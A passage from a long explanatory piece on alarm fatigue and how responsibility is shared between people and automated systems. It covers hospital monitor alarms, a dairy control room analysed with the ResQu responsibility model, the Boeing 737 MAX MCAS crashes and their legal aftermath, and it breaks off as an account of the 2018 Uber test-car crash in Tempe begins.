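Hospitals can reduce alarms by training staff, without waiting for new equipment. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which training nurses in best practice cut critical monitor alarms in one unit by 43 per cent. They add that such training takes time and money, and that hospital staff rarely get enough of it. They also warn against removing too many false alarms, because staff may assume that the monitor is perfect and stop looking at the patient's readings. The eye-tracking results suggest that this concern is justified, but it isn't a good reason to keep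 a monitor whose alarms are false nine times in ten. Onnasch's students did better overall with the most reliable alarm, even though they watched the gauges less.

### Alarms that show how likely trouble is

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than one level, so that a yellow warning can mean a fault is possible and a red alarm that one is almost certain. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students work in the simulated chemical plant with either a simple one-level alarm or one of two graded alarms. The three systems detected faults equally well and differed only in how they labelled their alerts. In every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system sent 68 alerts. The students again had no way of checking the alerts.

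| System | Alert | Share true | Number sent | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

With graded alarms, people answered every red alert and made fewer needless repairs. But they did not miss significantly fewer faults, because about half of the real faults triggered yellow warnings, which people mostly ignored. As the table shows, the 16 red alerts in the two-level system included about 14 real faults, and the 52 yellow warnings included about 15.

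Wiczorek and colleagues also doubt that the extra levels themselves caused the difference. With the three-level system, people responded to red and amber and treated yellow almost like green. They may have been using it as a simple alarm with a higher threshold, in which case a simple alarm with that threshold might work just as well. This is consistent with an earlier experiment they cite, in which a higher threshold improved compliance without changing the number of misses.

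Reducing needless actions helps a hospital because each one takes a nurse away from another patient. But a designer who adds a yellow alert level should expect staff to ignore most yellow alerts, and should not use that level for anything a ward must not miss.

### Letting people check

Access to the raw data had the largest effect of any remedy tested in the laboratory. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check any alarm against a reading that was always correct. Each check took about eight seconds and kept the student from working on the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only one alarm in ten was true, students checked nearly every alarm and made the right decision on 98 per cent of them.

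People were less accurate when more of the alarms were true. When 70 per cent were true, people often complied without checking, and only 82 per cent of their decisions were right. They seemed willing to risk a needless repair but not a missed fault, although both lost them the same number of points.

Checking alarms left students less time for other work. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where checking wasn't possible. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference to how often people did it, and only 3 of 60 participants ignored most of their alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect on people's behaviour, and earlier research had found that a heavier workload makes the cry-wolf effect stronger.

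An eight-second check for each of the 187 audible alarms would take 25 minutes per bed per day. If the nurse has to walk to the bedside and each check takes a minute, the checks would take more than three hours. Looking at the screen was also not always enough, because the San Francisco monitors displayed only two of the seven leads, and often not the one that showed a normal heartbeat. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one lead showed that the alarm was false. A nurse who looked at the screen could have seen what appeared to be a dying patient, and would have had to print all seven leads to find out otherwise.

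### Who answered for a death in 2010

Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death in 2010 at a prestigious American medical centre. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the main public health insurance schemes, reported that this was "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death".

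The nurses had role responsibility because answering alarms was their job. They probably had a good deal of causal responsibility too. Unlike the warehouse guard whose alert arrived forty minutes late, they got alarms while the patient's heart was still beating, and a quick response might have changed the outcome. But the agency described the missed alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue, which the whole unit shared. If nobody on the unit noticed the alarms, it is hard to explain the death by one person's carelessness.

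Later measures put new duties mainly on hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about alarms in 2013. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. The Commission made alarm safety a national goal for hospitals in 2014, with further requirements due in 2016.

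It makes sense to start with the hospital, because it chooses the standard settings for every bed. The manufacturer had set the San Francisco monitors to show a silent message for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance that guidelines say needs no treatment. The hospital changed the message to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. Of these warnings, 95 per cent were false, and none was connected with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

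The manufacturer controls parts of the monitor that no hospital can change. It wrote the software, which failed to use a good lead when the others were poor, and it fixed the settings of every technical alarm, including the foghorn tone that sounds when a sensor fails. Nurses can change other settings but often don't. The monitors had a pacemaker mode, meant to stop them from mistaking the pacemaker's beats for a dangerous rhythm, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Drew and colleagues recommend that the device prompt staff to adjust its settings to the patient, which would make the manufacturer responsible for the reminder and leave the nurse responsible for acting on it.

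A nurse can also silence an alarm from the central desk without going to the bedside. If the patient then dies, silencing the alarm is the easiest act to identify and blame, even though the hospital had already chosen the monitor's settings and the manufacturer had already written its software.

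## A dairy control room and the measurement of an operator's share

Alerts in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory were almost never false, unlike the alarms on the San Francisco wards, which were mostly false and which nurses had good reason to doubt. An operator at the factory did best to obey every alert, even though this would ruin a tank of milk about once a month.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines how responsible a dairy control-room operator is for milk lost after a false sensor signal. An operator and a shift supervisor look after 30 milk tanks in 12-hour shifts. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with cleaning fluid, ready for the next delivery. About once a month, an electrical short makes one of the 30 sensors signal "empty" while the tank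 still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, detergent pours into the milk. About five minutes later, green product comes out on the production line, and the workers there raise the alarm.

An operator who suspects a false alert can go and look, which means leaving the control room for about 15 minutes, climbing a ladder and opening the lid.

### The price of a doubt

A tank of milk lasts about four hours and cleaning takes one hour, so each tank produces 4.8 true alerts a day. Over a 27-day working month, the 30 tanks produce 3,888 true alerts and one false alert. Douer and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 99.975 per cent.

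The operators also have their own evidence, because they connect the delivery pipes by hand and may remember filling a particular tank. They estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly nine times in ten. At that rate, an operator will doubt about 389 true alerts a month and, usually, the one false alert. So even if the operator thinks after an alert that there is still milk in the tank, the chance that it is empty is 99.775 per cent.

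Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, for the milk and the detergent. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels in delayed production. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected costs are:

- Flush anyway: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- Go and look: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

If p is the chance that the alert is true, inspecting is cheaper only when

p × 750 < (1 − p) × 5,040,

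which means that p must be below 5,040 / 5,790, or about 87 per cent. For a doubt to bring p down that far, the operator's memory would have to be right about 998 times in 1,000.

An operator who always obeys costs the factory about 5,040 shekels a month, while one who inspects whenever in doubt would climb the ladder some 14 times a day and cost it about 292,000. But the operator's interests may differ from the factory's. The factory doesn't fine operators for ruining milk, but they lose standing with managers and production workers when they do, so an operator might inspect a tank to protect his reputation.

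### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and colleagues conclude that this operator's causal responsibility is zero. They base this on the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, which Douer and Meyer built from information theory. For a system that only alerts or stays silent, the formula is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X).

X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is:

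H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Somebody who presses a button half the time, unpredictably, has an entropy of 1 bit, and somebody who always presses it has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the system's output is known:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y).

It also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the joint entropy of action and output minus the entropy of the output. The dairy paper misprints the last term as H(X), but the misprint doesn't affect its result.

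Suppose a system alerts half the time. If the operator always follows it, the output fully predicts the action, and the operator's share is 0. If the operator ignores the system and tosses a coin, the output doesn't help predict the action, and the share is 100 per cent. An operator who follows the system nine times in ten, whether or not it alerts, has a share of about 47 per cent, because the occasional disagreements are hard to predict.

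In the dairy, the cheapest policy is to flush after every alert and only then. The alert then fully determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's share are both zero. The operator could raise that share only by inspecting some tanks, which would cost the factory more.

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon that picks out targets and alerts an operator. With the values they chose, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero above three times as good. When the calculation ignored time, the share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it. They concluded that someone who contributes almost nothing can formally satisfy a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

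### How five employees judged the operator

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to a control room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated whether the operator in each incident had acted properly and how responsible he was for the loss, from 0 to 100 per cent.

In the first story, the supervisor fills a tank and leaves the control room for another task. Half an hour later a false alert arrives, and the operator immediately flushes the tank. The factory loses 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The operator who answered the questionnaire thought this was mostly the right action, because the alerts are reliable and arrive all day. The other four respondents thought it was wrong and gave the operator in the story full or nearly full responsibility.

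In the second case, a tired operator flushes a tank that had received milk some hours earlier, causing a loss of 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and the two managers now gave him only part of the responsibility, while the production worker still gave him all of it. The smaller loss may explain the change, but the alert was also more plausible, and the answers don't show how much each mattered.

The operator in the third story doubts a true alert and goes to check, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of his decision, although it was the only one of the three that was wrong when judged by expected costs. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay. These three held him responsible for a loss in every story, whether he had obeyed the alert or questioned it.

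Only five people answered, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They say a factory often has too few people in such jobs for a proper survey. They compare the pattern to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation.

The answers have another possible explanation. The questionnaire asked how responsible the operator was for the losses, and "responsible" has several meanings. The supervisor explained that the operator could have called him back to ask, which sounds like a complaint about a neglected duty. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, equally for humans and machines. If the supervisor believed that operators ought to consult him, he could blame this one without misjudging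 the alert's influence.

Such a duty would have been expensive, though. Each minute of delay cost 50 shekels, so asking the supervisor about every doubtful alert would have been worth the cost only if the answer took less than about 14 seconds.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

The operator's share of zero in the dairy applies to an operator who always makes the cheapest choice. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested how closely real people match such predictions.

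In the first of two experiments, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had sorted the item. Forty percent of the items were defective. A correct decision earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two.

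Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half had rectangles that were hard to tell apart. Every student worked through 100 items with each of two systems. The more accurate system caught 87 per cent of the defects and flagged 13 per cent of the intact items, while the less accurate one caught 69 per cent and flagged 31 per cent.

Douer and Meyer compared three values for the operator's share. The theoretical share is the ResQu score of a perfectly rational person in the same position. The measured share applies the same formula to what the students did. The felt share comes from the students' answers to three questions about how much they had relied on the system. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a larger contribution by the student.

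| Student's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Difficult | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except for students who had the difficult task and the accurate system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overrated their own judgment and overruled the system too often. Together, the students and the system distinguished defective items from intact ones less well than the system would have alone. A high score therefore shows that a person influenced the decisions, but the influence may have been harmful.

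The second experiment gave 30 students the difficult task and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One had an alert threshold that suited the students' points. The other had a much lower threshold. It caught 99.6 per cent of the defects but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items, so only 51 per cent of its red lights marked real defects. The theoretical share was 12 per cent with the first system and 73 per cent with the second. The students' measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent, and their felt shares were 2.3 and 4.2. A designer can roughly double how much of the decision falls to the person by moving the threshold alone.

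The low threshold also made the students overrule green lights more readily, even though these were correct 99 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent with the other system. This is further evidence against Meyer's earlier proposal that false alarms reduce compliance but do not affect reliance. However, only about a fifth of the low-threshold system's lights were green, so the students had little chance to learn how dependable green was.

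Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the theoretical and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and the measured and felt shares at 0.94. These correlations are between six averages, which are less noisy than individual results. The participants were also mostly engineering students who learned after every item whether they had been right. A dairy operator who follows a true alert gets no such feedback and may go a month without seeing a false alert.

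### Watching somebody else decide

The dairy paper cites these experiments as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but Douer and Meyer's fuller account reports that students rated another person's responsibility much like their own. However, the questions about oneself and about the other person differed, so Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers before comparing them. Rescaling can hide a general tendency to rate others higher.

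Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, made a more direct comparison. In each of 30 pairs of students, one did the difficult version of the sorting task while the other sat behind and watched, able to see the rectangles, lights, decisions and results. The two broadly agreed on how able the person and the system were, and on the person's share. They differed over bad outcomes, which those doing the task tended to attribute to the system more than to their own limits. The watchers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the other student's responsibility.

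This disagreement is milder than the one in the dairy, where the operator rated the responsibility for the first loss as low and the shift supervisor rated it as full. The watchers had seen every light and result, whereas a finance chief normally hears only about the ruined milk. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators and managers regular figures on how well the system performs and how much the operator contributes.

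Other research suggests that a supervisory role attracts responsibility. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* held the supervisor of a supervised AI system or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* addresses the same question for driving.

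### Averages and single events

ResQu needs probabilities that are known and constant. The dairy's figure of 99.975 per cent is an average over 30 sensors, equivalent to one false alert per tank every 30 months, and one bad sensor could be much worse. If a single tank gave more than about two false alerts a month, an operator who doubted one of its alerts would do better to climb the ladder. The right score for that tank would then no longer be zero, but nobody would know until someone counted its false alerts.

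Douer and Meyer acknowledge the assumption. They recommend repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the result settles, and testing how much it changes with different inputs. They add that the ratio between the person's ability and the machine's often narrows the answer enough, even when neither ability is known exactly. This advice works well for a designer comparing two systems but is less useful to an investigator after a rare failure, who may have only one event to go on.

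The score also averages over good and bad evidence. An operator who filled the tank himself ten minutes ago knows far more than one who vaguely remembers a delivery, but the same figure of nine in ten covers both. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, responded with two measures for a single past event. They open with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and two other senior managers resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether ignoring a warning should always have that result.

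The first measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision:

share = D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, own)].

"Both" is the probability estimate a rational person would reach from all the evidence, "system" the estimate from the system's output alone, and "own" the estimate from the person's observation alone. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical estimates to 1 for estimates that do not overlap. If the person's observation does not change the estimate, "both" equals "system" and the share is zero.

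The second measure, which they call reasonability, compares the expected value U of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonability = e^(U chosen) / e^(U best).

In the worked example, one item in five is a signal, and a system has classified an item as one. The system's output alone puts the chance that the item is a signal at about 72 per cent, while the person's own observation alone puts it at 1 per cent. Combined, the two give 8 per cent, so the person rejects the item, which turns out to have been a signal.

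The person supplied 79 per cent of the information, so the decision to reject the item was largely human, and it led to a loss. But rejecting the item had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, so the decision's reasonability was 100 per cent. Measuring influence and reasonability separately lets an investigator conclude that someone had a large influence on a bad outcome and still chose well.

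The reasonability score depends on the units of cost, which is a technical weakness. When the dairy operator doubts an alert, inspecting costs on average about 737 shekels more than flushing. Measured in shekels, the reasonability of inspecting is e^(−737), which is practically zero. Measured in thousands of shekels, it is e^(−0.737), or about 48 per cent. The ranking of the two actions stays the same, but a court can't use the score to judge how unreasonable the worse one was until somebody has justified a scale. Douer and Meyer observe that their scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, which they attribute to the exponential function.

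### Influence, fault and liability

The dairy operator could have prevented the loss even though his share is zero. The milk would have survived if he had left the button alone, whereas the warehouse guard, whose alert came forty minutes late, could not have saved the building. ResQu measures only how far the operator's choices vary independently of the alerts.

Another model, which Douer and Meyer discuss, starts from that simpler sense of causing something. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's action to decide the outcome. The dairy operator's action did decide it, so N is 0 and his responsibility is 1, the maximum. Douer and Meyer object that this model treats the world as deterministic and applies to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs the average effect over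 many future events. Their objection is a good reason to use ResQu for designing control rooms, but a weaker reason to use it for deciding who was at fault in a past incident.

Using the score to assign blame would also have a perverse effect, because in the model a person's share rises with ability. An operator who never bothers to remember which tanks are full has little information of his own and should rely on the alerts even more, so his share is as low as a careful colleague's, or lower. The formula takes his ability as given, but his moral responsibility depends partly on whether he should have paid more attention, and his liability may depend on what his training and written instructions required.

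Douer and Meyer offer the score as an additional tool for policy and legal decisions, without claiming that it settles them, and say they are not prescribing how to involve people in a process. They worry mainly about the opposite mistake, in which an operator bears the full legal and psychological burden of a failure to which he contributed little, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

ResQu also doesn't divide the machine's share of responsibility among the people behind it, who include the sensor's manufacturer, the maintenance staff and the factory's managers. False alerts cost the dairy about 60,000 shekels a year if every operator obeys them. A second sensor on each tank might cost less than that over its lifetime. The control system also displays readings from milk-flow sensors, so it might be able to hold back an "empty" alert for a tank that had received milk half an hour earlier. The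 operator could only press the button or climb the ladder, but managers could order either change.

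## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about how fast pilots respond

Unlike the dairy operator, who got a reliable alert and did best by obeying it, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners got several alerts at once. None of them identified the automatic system that was pushing the aircraft's nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

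The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved part of the tail without sending any alert, and nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that it existed. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that this "undisclosed" system got all its data from a single faulty sensor.

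### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle was already high. MCAS was meant to counter this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's setting, called the trim, makes the aircraft tend to fly nose-up or nose-down.

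According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the original version worked like this:

1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle from one vane passed a threshold that depended on speed.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. In both accidents the first movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds.
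3. If the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If they did so and the angle still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

With a working vane, this cycle ends by itself because lowering the nose reduces the angle. A broken vane can keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS keeps pushing the nose down. On flight 610, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. The flight recorder stored both readings, and the difference could have revealed the fault, but MCAS didn't compare them.

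### Three flights with a faulty reading

The Lion Air aircraft had already flown once with this fault, under a different crew. As its nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the whole flight. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and they trimmed it back up each time before noticing that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it out again. The crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight.

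The crew of flight 610 got the same warnings. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. After MCAS pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They trimmed against each push but did not fully undo the last few.

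On flight 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right vane's. The stick shaker started, the instruments showed conflicting readings, and a general "Master Caution" alert came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, then fully corrected a second push. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them.

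This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The cutout switches had also disconnected the electric trim, the easiest way to correct the imbalance. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder registered two short nose-up trim inputs, which suggests somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft pitched down.

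### The assumption of an immediate response

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer must classify how serious each possible failure would be. More serious failures bring stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing classified unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could.

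That classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately trim against it. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser: hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cutout switches, and trim by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. In the earlier threshold formula, this amounts to setting r, the chance that a person responds and prevents the harm, close to 1.

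The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. But in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS movement in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. One pilot's slow response can't establish how fast pilots usually respond, but it was a good reason to test more of them. On flight 302, the captain first used his trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser.

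As well as responding quickly, the crew of flight 610 needed to work out that the stabiliser was moving by itself and disconnect it. They trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, but each correction gained them only a few seconds. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, but on this flight the movement stopped and started, partly because the pilots' own corrections interrupted it.

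Boeing did test pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and left out the faulty vane that could cause it. The pilots in these tests therefore had a much simpler problem than the accident crews:

| What the pilots could notice | Boeing's simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
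| Stick shaker warning of a stall | No | Yes |
| Messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Master Caution alert | No | Flight 302 |

In the simulator, every sign indicated a stabiliser problem, but in the real cockpits the stick shaker suggested an imminent stall and the messages suggested faulty instruments. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser.

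### The recommendations on multiple alerts

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. US rules already required that pilots be able to understand each alert when others were active, but the FAA had given manufacturers no clear instructions for testing this. A joint FAA-industry study had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

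The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The FAA should require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and tell foreign regulators about the problem. The board also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and to write those methods into its rules. It recommended that the FAA set standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action comes first, and then require those tools on aircraft.

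The last two recommendations address the difficulty of tracing many alerts to one cause, which faster reactions would not solve. When many systems use the same bad reading, each can raise its own alert. The NTSB compared the accidents to the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew recognize that the airspeed probes were blocked.

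### The alert that most aircraft lacked

Boeing had designed an alert, "AOA DISAGREE", for when the two vanes gave different readings. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that the display software activated it only on aircraft whose airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and most airlines had not. Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, but the company decided that the error did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

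It is hard to know whether the alert would have saved flight 610 once it was in the air. It would have given the pilots one more message, which wouldn't have mentioned MCAS. The alert could have been more useful on the ground the night before. The captain of the previous flight told an engineer about the speed and altitude messages and a warning light for another system, none of which identified the vane. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing alert among nine contributing factors, partly because the alert could have helped maintenance staff find the fault. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' recommendation that Boeing and the FAA ensure that delivered aircraft "have intended system functionality".

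### A new law and an exemption

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying any airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Another provision, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data or other technical evidence and on the consensus of human-factors experts. It takes effect only after the FAA has issued certain regulations.

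The 737's older alerting system did not meet the new standard, and the FAA had not certified the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by the two-year deadline. In December 2022, Congress exempted any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. Boeing could therefore keep the old system, which helps airlines whose pilots fly several versions of the 737. In return, Congress required two improvements across the MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes them as a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch for silencing false stall and overspeed warnings.

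Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes software that checks whether each vane behaves as it should, for example by rotating briefly to a high value at take-off. If a vane doesn't, the software blocks or replaces its reading and displays "AOA FAIL" with the side affected. Boeing's engineers checked several million flight records and concluded that the software would have caught every vane failure in them. This was the company's own check against past failures, and a new kind of failure might still get through. The switch is a backup for that case, but it can also silence a true stall warning, so pilots must be sure that the warning is false before they use it.

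Boeing had already announced changes to MCAS itself in 2019. The system would act only when both vanes agreed, push the nose down only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. These changes reduce the need for pilots to diagnose a fault quickly and correctly, whereas a clearer alert would only make the diagnosis easier.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 (FAA, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA approved the larger model on 20 October, which started the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Under the US law, new MAX aircraft must have the two improvements from October 2027, and nobody may operate an older one without them from October 2029.

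### Should trained crews have coped?

There is a serious case that the pilots should have responded correctly. The runaway stabiliser procedure existed, pilots were supposed to know it by heart, and it worked on the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed. After the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the stabiliser trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later. In 2022, the NTSB commented on Ethiopia's draft final report, agreeing that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but arguing that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

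One crew's recovery shows that recovery was possible, but not that crews could be relied on to achieve it. That crew recognised the problem only after several MCAS movements, and their captain briefly switched MCAS back on. The crew of flight 302 apparently found the right switches under far more pressure than the simulator tests involved, but were left with an aircraft that was hard to hold level. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would cope, but Boeing's classification was justified only if nearly all crews would.

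An investigator can conclude that a crew made mistakes and still find that the manufacturer should have expected them. The NTSB notes that experts generally want aircraft designed so that human errors have limited consequences. The objection to Boeing's assessment therefore holds even if a crew that performed better would have survived. Blaming only the pilots would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, especially the crew of flight 610, who could not have known about MCAS.

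### Who answered for the crashes

According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the Indonesian investigators identified Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the crash would not have happened without other factors. Euronews (2019) summarised these as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The FAA also contributed by accepting Boeing's safety assessment and by issuing guidance that allowed the assumption about how fast pilots respond.

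American prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots needed. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against the company took longer. The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and met certain conditions. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). Its author, Paul Cassell, represents victims' families and argues that if Boeing had been honest about MCAS, the resulting training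 would have prevented both crashes.

In 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new agreement required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that he still criticized the deal, saying it "fails to secure the necessary accountability". A federal appeals court refused to revive the case on 31 March 2026, and AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over.

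Civil claims continued, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports an August 2026 award to the family of an engineer who died on flight 302. The criminal cases against Forkner and Boeing concerned what the FAA had been told about MCAS, so neither required a court to decide whether it was reasonable to assume pilots would recognise the failure and respond at once.

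## The Uber test car in Tempe and the suppressed emergency response

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. The software was driving, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

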